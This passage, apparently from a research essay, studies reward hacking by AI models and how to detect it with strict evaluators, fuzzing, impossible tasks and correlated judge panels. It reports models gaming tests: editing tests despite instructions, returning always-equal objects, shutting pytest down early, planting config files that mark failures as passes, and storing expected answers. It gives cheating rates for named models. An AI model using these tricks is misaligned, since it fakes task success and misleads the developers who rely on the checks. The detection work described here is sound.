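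In later experiments on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues dropped the held-out tests and relied on the judge. They found no clear trend in reward hacking over time across all developers, but it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of these problems honestly and may still cheat on harder ones.

### Three signs of a known exploit

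A program can also pass by interfering with the software that runs the tests. New tests don't help in that case, because the program can interfere with those too. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the test inputs the same and changed how they ran the tests.

Their lax evaluator uses pytest, a common testing tool for Python programs. Pytest runs the submitted code and loads the submitted files, which gives a dishonest program several ways to interfere. Hu and colleagues looked for three:

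- The program shuts pytest down early with a signal that means success, before any failure goes on record.
- The program returns an object that claims to be equal to everything, so any comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- The program includes a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

Their strict evaluator doesn't use pytest. It loads the program in a separate process, calls the required function directly, and compares the result with the expected answer as text. A program that shuts down early returns no answer, so it fails. An object whose equality check always returns true doesn't affect the text comparison. The evaluator also never loads the configuration file.

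Hu and colleagues confirm a submission s as a hack only if it shows three signs together:

hack(s) = 1 exactly when D(s) ≠ ∅, E_lax(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0

Here D(s) is the set of known mechanisms that a scanning program finds in the code, and the two E's are the evaluators' verdicts.

They had reasons not to rely on any one of these signs. A pass under the lax evaluator may be honest. Suspicious code may never run, or it may sit beside a correct solution that would have passed without it. And a program that passes only the lax evaluator may have failed the strict one for an unrelated reason, such as an answer in an unexpected form. Requiring all three makes a false accusation much less likely, at the cost of missing some exploits:

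| Submission | Known mechanism | Lax | Strict | Confirmed hack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that shuts pytest down early | Yes | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Correct program with an unused shutdown command | Yes | Pass | Pass | No |
| Correct answer in a form the strict evaluator can't match | No | Pass | Fail | No |
| Wrong answer that interferes with pytest in a new way | No | Pass | Fail | No |
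| Program that stores the expected answers | No | Pass | Pass | No |

The verdict is wrong in the last two rows. A new kind of interference shows the same signs as a legitimate program that the strict evaluator misjudges, so the criterion can't distinguish them and somebody has to read the code. A correct program that contained an unused shutdown command and gave its answer in an unexpected form would show all three signs and count as a hack.

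### What the strict evaluator revealed

Hu and colleagues used the criterion to follow four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 programming problems. The reward came from the lax evaluator and a check on the format of the model's reasoning. In one setting, the instructions described the three mechanisms. The lax pass rate rose in all four models, but the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

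In another setting, the models had read about the testing software in documents during earlier training, and their instructions said nothing about hacking. All four models still learned to hack, and the known mechanisms accounted for most of the gap between lax and strict pass rates. Two Qwen models also passed the strict evaluator on some problems, mostly with programs that stored the expected answers instead of computing them. The strict evaluator uses the same test inputs as the lax one, so it accepts these programs too.

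The researchers then showed other models example programs that a trained Qwen model had written for different problems and that had passed the lax evaluator. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 could revise failed programs using the lax evaluator's error messages, it produced at least one confirmed hack in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

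These figures count only successful uses of the three known mechanisms. A low rate doesn't show that a model solved the problems honestly, because it may have tried one of these mechanisms and failed, or used a different one.

Hu and colleagues also had language models review submissions before release. These reviewers blocked most of the hacks, but even the strictest ones rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they were told that the program had passed the lax evaluator. In an evaluator family, a judge that is given another evaluator's verdict may partly repeat it, which would make the verdicts agree more often without providing more evidence.

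### Fuzzing the evaluator before training

All these tests require a model to submit something first. A developer can look for an evaluator's mistakes earlier by giving it deliberately wrong answers. This is a form of fuzzing, in which software engineers feed a program many strange inputs to find faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to three kinds of evaluator: checkers for mathematical answers, checkers for commands that a model sends to other software, and test suites for small programs.

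Fuzzing avoids part of the circularity problem because the tester builds a wrong answer on purpose, for instance by putting the right number early in a text whose final answer is a different number. An evaluator that accepts this answer has made a mistake, provided the tester described the task correctly.

Ray wrote a deliberately faulty mathematics checker, command checker and test suite, and a stricter version of each for comparison. Answers that only the faulty version accepts show where to look for exploits. Averaged over ten runs, the faulty versions accepted 83% of the wrong answers in the mathematics checker, 87% in the command checker and 56% in the test suite. The stricter versions accepted none of them.

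The perfect record of the stricter versions isn't very informative, because Ray designed them with the same list of mistakes in mind as the wrong answers. The results are more useful for showing which repairs matter. Each row below starts with one of the faulty evaluators and adds checks one at a time:

| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted as Ray added checks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (120 wrong answers) | 100 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after checking for contradictions; 0 after requiring exact numbers |
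| Commands (500 wrong answers) | 437 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after banning extra fields; 62 after banning duplicate fields; 0 after requiring nothing but the command |
| Programs (100 wrong answers) | 55 at first; 26 after ignoring printed text and checking returned values; 0 after adding hidden tests |

The check for contradictions did not change the count, apparently because the check before it had already caught the same answers. It might have looked valuable if the checks had run in a different order.

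Ray also measured how quickly a search would find the mistakes. A simple search that drew from a fixed pool of answer templates, with only the reward as feedback, found an exploit of the faulty mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in the rest. A real model chooses from far more possible answers, so it might need longer. But training involves a great many attempts, and each success makes similar answers more likely.

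When Ray let a search optimise its templates against the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.967, but the stricter checker accepted only about 15% of the answers. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, all of it went to answers that checker accepted, but it was lower, at 0.762, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have preferred the faulty checker.

### Fuzzing real checkers

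Ray also tried three existing tools on some of the same cases. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematical answers. All ten mentioned the right number in ordinary prose but didn't mark it as the final answer, which Ray's task required. Ray calls this a mismatch between two ideas of what counts as an answer. A developer who only wants the right number somewhere in the text might accept those ten, but they are exploits if the task requires the model to commit to a final answer.

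A second checker, built on the mathematics library SymPy, rejected all 60 wrong answers. Ray warns that a stricter checker may gain accuracy by parsing fewer formats, and this one could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. It still accepted all 40 correct answers.

The third tool, jsonschema, checks whether structured data has the required form. It accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so it never checked the part of the answer that was wrong. The set also contained no correct commands, so a program that rejected everything would have got the same score. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a checker could read, and how many it accepted, alongside its error rate.

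### Answers in ordinary language

A tester can change an essay's form but keep its meaning, then see whether a language-model judge's verdict changes. Although the change is to the solution, it tests the evaluator, as renaming a variable in a proof does. The tester can't replace arbitrary train names in an essay or run it on held-out inputs.

Suppose a judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. When a tester rewrites the answer's bulleted list as a paragraph with the same content, the score drops to 5. When the tester instead replaces a correct fact in the original answer with a false one, the score drops only to 7.5. An optimiser working against this judge would raise its score more by adding lists than by checking facts.

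The comparison works only if the rewritten answer means the same thing as the original. Removing the headings from a table of prices, for example, may leave readers unable to tell which price belongs to which product, and a lower score would then be fair. Someone has to check a sample of the rewritten answers, preferably without knowing how the judge scored them. The test is also better evidence about the judge than about any one answer, since an accurate answer may depend on a neat list for its high score and still be genuine.

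A test can also change the judge, but the result depends on what the new judge shares with the old one. Developers often give judges a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Scale Labs, found that a stronger judge reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent it when the rubric left out important ways an answer could be bad.

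In the paper's experiments, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model had mostly improved on rubric items that rewarded completeness or the presence of particular content, but its factual accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined. A larger set of judges using the same rubric would mostly have confirmed the improvement, because the rubric itself omitted the qualities that declined.

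### Which exploits each test can detect

A test that changes one part of the evaluator detects exploits that depend on that part. Most exploits therefore get past at least one otherwise sensible test:

| Exploit | A test that detects it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that lists trains by name | Renaming the trains | Checking the labels of the original trains |
| A rule that lists each train's full description | Trying the rule on new trains | Renaming the trains |
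| A program that stores the visible test answers | Held-out tests | A strict evaluator with the same test inputs |
| A program that shuts the test software down early | A strict evaluator outside that software | Held-out tests in the same software |
| A heuristic that suits the test collection | A judge that reads the code | Held-out tests from the same collection |
| An answer that exploits an omission in a rubric | Judges without the rubric | A stronger judge with the rubric |

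Fuzzing isn't in the table because it can in principle find any of these weaknesses before a model does, but only if the tester thinks to try the kind of wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. Someone who fuzzed the train evaluator with lists of names would have discovered that it accepts them, but might never have thought to try lists of full descriptions.

Combining tests helps when they change different parts of the evaluator. Running held-out inputs outside pytest would catch both the program that stores visible answers and the one that shuts pytest down. It would still miss a heuristic that happened to work on all the held-out inputs. Each added test also adds a chance of rejecting a genuine solution. The counts in these studies come mostly from models that had not trained against the test being used, and optimisation against a known test could lower its detection rate.

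Only some of these tests carry over to formal proofs. Testers can use another kernel as the strict evaluator and the Lean Kernel Arena's invalid files for fuzzing. Held-out tests have no obvious counterpart. A tester can apply a rule about trains to trains the model hasn't seen, or run a program on new inputs, and compare the results with the right answers, but a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 makes no further predictions to check.

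## What a general test could establish

No single change of evaluator catches every exploit, so anyone designing a general test has to combine several changes and decide what the results show together. The following procedure does this in five steps:

1. **State the intended criterion** without mentioning any evaluator. "Gives the right output for every input the specification allows" is a criterion, but "passes the tests" is not.
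2. **Build a family of evaluators with different likely flaws.** List the ways a solution could pass without meeting the criterion, and for each one include an evaluator that would reject such a solution.
3. **Measure acceptance**, both for the solution in question and for solutions already known to be genuine or wrong. Record rejections separately from failures to reach a verdict.
4. **Trace each disagreement to its cause** before blaming the solution or an evaluator.
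5. **Keep some evaluators away from the optimiser**, and use them only when training is over.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated a process similar to these steps. One of their task sets has 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, where language-model agents do practical work on the command line and a program checks the results. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, searched for ways to pass without doing the work, then repaired the checking program and searched again.

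They accepted a repair only if it passed three checks. A reviewer had to confirm that the repair had not changed the task, known legitimate solutions still had to pass, and a model that had seen neither the answer nor the checker's code still had to solve the task. These checks matter because a repair can easily exclude honest work. After a single round of repairs without them, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 94.4% to 83.0%. With the checks, it was 93.8%.

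The full process reduced Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 69.9% of attempts to 12.1%, although Opus 5 is a stronger model than Luna and took no part in the repairs. When Opus 5 could read the checker's code, however, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, classified which successes counted as cheating, so these figures omit any exploit it missed.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

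Suppose that 20% of the solutions that one evaluator has accepted are exploits, and that someone runs all of them through a second checker. Let a be the share of the exploits that pass the second checker, and b the share of the genuine solutions that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a solution is an exploit after a pass is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

and after a fail it is

0.2(1 − a) / (0.2(1 − a) + 0.8(1 − b))

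With 1,000 solutions, a = 5% and b = 98%, the second checker passes 10 of the 200 exploits and 784 of the 800 genuine solutions. A solution that passes therefore has a 10/794 chance of being an exploit, or about 1.3%. Of the 206 solutions that fail, 190 are exploits, or about 92%. The results change a lot with a and b:

| Exploits that pass | Genuine solutions that pass | Chance of an exploit after a pass | Chance of an exploit after a fail |
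|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 1.3% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% | 11% | 86% |
| 5% | 70% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 100% | 98% | 20% | 0% |

Flaws that the second checker shares with the first mostly reduce the value of a pass. If half of the exploits use such a flaw, a pass lowers the chance of an exploit only from 20% to 11%. The second checker may also be incomplete, which mostly reduces the value of a fail. If it rejects 30% of genuine solutions, more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

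The 44% in the third row is close to a figure Zhang (2026) reports for a real pair of evaluators in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a small programming model on short Python tasks with about three tests each, then ran the rewarded programs on a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite confirmed a real error in about 48% of them. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. A developer who treated every failure as an exploit would have been wrong about half the time.

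*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and gives rates that can replace the invented ones. On a set of mathematics problems, one language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With those rates and the same 20% starting point, a pass lowers the chance of an exploit to 9% and a fail raises it to 51%. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so a fail would raise the chance of an exploit to 71%.

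These estimates are probably too favourable to the language-model checker. Its 33.6% is an average over wrong answers in general, but the calculation should use the rate for wrong answers that the first evaluator has already accepted. The two rates are equal only if the evaluators make mistakes independently.

### Agreement among independent methods

In the philosophy of science, Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. A solution that is robust in this sense is evaluator-broad, but it may still be solution-narrow. Wimsatt's method also includes finding how far the agreement extends and explaining where it fails, which corresponds to tracing disagreements to their causes.

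If m independent methods each go wrong with probability p, they all go wrong with probability pᵐ. If three independent checkers each pass 5% of exploits, only one exploit in 8,000 would pass all three. Someone who initially gave a solution a 20% chance of being an exploit would lower that to about one in 30,000 after it passed all three.

If half of the exploits use a flaw common to all three checkers, at least half pass all three, and the chance after three passes is about 12%. This is no better than the 11% after one pass, because the additional checkers only remove exploits that don't use the flaw.

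Wimsatt recognised this danger and gave an example from biology. By the 1970s, several mathematical models appeared to support the same conclusion, that group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, is rarely important. The modellers included both supporters and critics of the idea. But in experiments with flour beetles, Michael Wade found that group selection could be strong enough to overwhelm selection among individuals.

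Wade then examined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions among them. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Each assumption made group selection look weaker, so the models' agreement was illusory. Wimsatt warns that even the best investigators can miss such failures of independence for a long time.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that strict independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water, and he then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals. These experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense, because they all used water and shared many other conditions. If one had been misleading, the others probably would have been too. Scientists were still right to treat them as varied evidence.

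Schupbach instead judges variety by the explanations that the tests rule out. Using other plants ruled out the possibility that the motion was peculiar to one kind of pollen, and using minerals ruled out the possibility that it was a sign of life. The same approach gives a practical meaning to "different likely flaws" in the procedure. If a Lean proof still passes after someone exports it to a separate process, its success didn't depend on sharing memory with the kernel. If it also passes a kernel that has a check the official one lacked, the missing check doesn't explain its success either. Each evaluator is chosen to rule out a particular explanation of how a false solution could have passed. The weakness is that people can't choose an evaluator to rule out an explanation they haven't thought of.

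### How independent are language-model judges?

Researchers can at least measure how often language-model judges make mistakes together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better answer in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

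This correlation can be turned into the rate that the calculation needs. If two judges each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that one errs given that the other has erred is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the chance that the second judge errs when the first has is about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68 gives a chance between 47% and 71%. The table's row in which half of the exploits pass is not especially pessimistic for a second opinion from a similar judge.

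A common summary of this dependence is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven model families to classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

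The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with similar individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. People also disagreed about some of the items, but Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's overall accuracy.

Choosing less similar judges helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five smaller and less accurate models raised this to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But the most accurate panel was the three leading models from different companies. Its majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The effective number of judges measures only variety, so a panel can have a higher effective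 number and still be less accurate.

The average correlation also misses some kinds of dependence. If a few judges share a blind spot, the average can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use a small set of trusted examples to see which judges fail on which items.

### An exploit that the whole family accepts

Counting verdicts more carefully cannot solve this problem. Suppose that every evaluator in a family accepts both an exploit x and a genuine solution y. A test that uses only the verdicts must treat x and y alike, because their verdicts are the same. Either it clears both and misses the exploit, or it flags both and rejects a genuine solution. A randomized test would flag both with the same probability.

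This argument holds for any number of evaluators and any weighting of their votes. Moya and colleagues' argument about training against a fixed verifier has the same form. Distinguishing x from y requires information from outside the verdicts, such as a reading of the solution, a check of the formal statement against the original problem, or a new evaluator with a different flaw.

Such exploits matter more when the family serves as a training reward. If the optimiser gets a reward only when every evaluator accepts, the family becomes a single evaluator whose exploits are the solutions that use flaws common to all its members.

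Suppose three checkers each accept one in 1,000 wrong files for unrelated reasons, and a shared flaw makes all three accept one in 100,000. In a million wrong files, the unrelated flaws would let about 0.001 files pass all three checkers, while the shared flaw would let about ten pass. An optimiser that keeps whatever passes would keep those ten, even though each checker rejects about 99.9% of wrong files. Knight and Leveson's student programs failed together on rare inputs in much the same way.

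An optimiser does not always find a flaw it could exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Training reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6% as the model learned the trick. When a different planted flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In Zhang's experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite did not grow over 400 training steps. The faults differed from task to task, so there was probably no single trick to learn. Zhang used only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

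An evaluator that the optimiser has never used may still reject the exploits that training produces. But once the optimiser trains on that evaluator, passing it may not be evidence that a solution is free of exploits, as in the last row of the table. For example, Helff and colleagues trained a model on renamed puzzles, so a renaming test would only repeat the check that the model had learned to pass.

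Developers can also optimise against a held-out evaluator without connecting it to the training program, by retraining whenever it rejects the result. If each training run ends in a new exploit that has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one exploit passes in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Developers can avoid this by recording how often they consult the evaluator and replacing it when they have used its verdicts to choose between training runs.

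An evaluator that is kept separate can still share flaws with the others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy against one judge and checked the results with a different, "gold" judge. The policy's outputs fooled the gold judge too, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a set of creative writing tasks. Likewise, the Collatz disproof passed the old version of nanoda without any training against it.

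### Changing the claim

Another option is to keep the evaluator fixed and change what the solution is supposed to establish. Replacing the theorem with a false statement should make a genuine proof fail, but a trick that never depended on the theorem may still work. The clearest case is a method that also proves False, because it shows that something is wrong without anyone having to find the underlying bug or consult a second checker.

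A genuine solution should still pass after a renaming, but no genuine solution should pass after a true claim is replaced with a false one, so passing in the second case indicates an exploit.

A tester can apply the same idea to judges by submitting one answer to unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem and a question about a capital city. If the judge accepts an empty opening such as "Thought Process:" as the answer to both, it is not checking the answer.

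Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, applied the idea to programming by making tasks deliberately impossible. Each task has a written specification and some tests. In one version, they changed the expected result of a single test to contradict the specification. For example, the specification may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. In another version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that the function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, so any model whose program passed had broken the instructions.

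A language model changed the tests, and some of the tasks it was meant to make impossible could still be solved. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran both the project's own fix and an empty fix against the altered tests, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed test and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They could not run this check on the LiveCodeBench contest problems, which had no standard solutions.

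GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed test. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite the instruction not to.
- They returned objects that claim to be equal to anything.
- They counted how often a test had called the function, so that they could give different results for the same input.
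- They wrote a special case for the altered test.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions and on what other options the model has. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving it a way to flag the problem for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. The models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the method can still be used to test them.

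A high score on impossible tasks shows that a model often cheats when honest success is impossible. It doesn't show that the model's solution to an ordinary task is an exploit, because the model may solve a task honestly when it can. The claim "the same method also proves False" is therefore ambiguous. If the method is a particular trick in a file, and that trick also proves False, the original file is an exploit. If the method is asking this model for a proof, a proof of False only makes the model's other proofs more suspicious.

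One can test a particular program by running it unchanged against contradictory tests, without asking the model again. A program that shuts down the testing software will still pass. A program that stores the original test answers will fail because those answers no longer match, and a heuristic that happens to suit the original tests will fail too. An honest program would also fail, so this version of the test catches only exploits that would work whatever the tests required.

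A correct proof of a badly translated theorem also passes the test. The proof that some even number n satisfies n − 5 = 0 in Lean relies on how Lean defines subtraction, and nobody can turn it into a proof of False. Similarly, a reward model that overvalues lists may still score a correct list higher than an incorrect one, so changing a fact in the answer would not reveal that most of the score came from the formatting.

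A useful variation for formal proofs keeps a theorem's assumptions and replaces only its conclusion with False. If a proof of the new statement passes, the assumptions contradict each other. This would expose the combinatorics problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found, where contradictory assumptions made a trivial proof possible. But it would also flag genuine theorems whose point is that certain assumptions cannot all be true. For example, the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational assumes that it equals a fraction and derives a contradiction. Someone still has to decide whether the contradiction is the point of the theorem or a mistake in its statement.

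### Averaging over solutions or over evaluators

A developer may want to build the test into training instead of applying it afterwards. One objective averages the scores of slightly altered versions of a solution, and another averages the solution's scores from a family of evaluators. A third takes the lowest score that any evaluator in the family gives.

The table compares them for a family of ten evaluators. Assume that each of the files in the first four rows survives about 3% of small changes, as the 40-symbol proof did, and that the meaningless text survives 95%:

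| Solution | Average over altered solutions | Average over evaluators | Minimum over evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof that all ten accept | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| A valid proof too demanding for one of the ten | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0 |
| An exploit that only one accepts | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0 |
| An exploit that all ten accept | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaningless text that only one accepts | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 |

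Averaging over altered solutions gives both valid proofs the same score as the exploits and scores the meaningless text higher than all of them. Averaging over evaluators scores the valid proofs well above the exploits that only one evaluator accepts. Neither evaluator-based objective lowers the score of the exploit that all ten evaluators accept.

Averaging scores across the evaluators still gives partial credit for fooling some of them. Suppose a policy can solve a hard problem honestly only 10% of the time, but can always produce an exploit that three of the ten evaluators accept. If failed attempts score nothing, honest attempts earn 0.1 on average and the exploit earns 0.3, so training would favour the exploit. Using the minimum score instead would give the exploit nothing, because the other seven evaluators reject it.

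The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one incomplete evaluator can reject a genuine solution and reduce its score to 0. If each evaluator independently rejects 2% of genuine solutions, a family of ten unanimously accepts about 82% of them, and a family of 36 about 48%. In the Lean Kernel Arena, 35 of the 36 checkers accept the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, so the average is 0.97 but the minimum is 0. The minimum is therefore best for a small family of evaluators that rarely reject correct work. A developer with less complete evaluators could instead require a large majority and have a person review the remaining disagreements.

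No voting rule is best in every case. Hossain and colleagues found that the better rule depended on whether most judges shared an error or only a small group did. They used trusted examples to choose between plain majority voting and more elaborate rules, and the procedure chose majority voting on all eight outside datasets. Kohli found that established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

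A larger family can also do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine judges together matched the human majority on 77.7% of items, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone matched it on 84.2%. A developer with one much better evaluator may do better to train on it and keep the weaker ones for checking the results.
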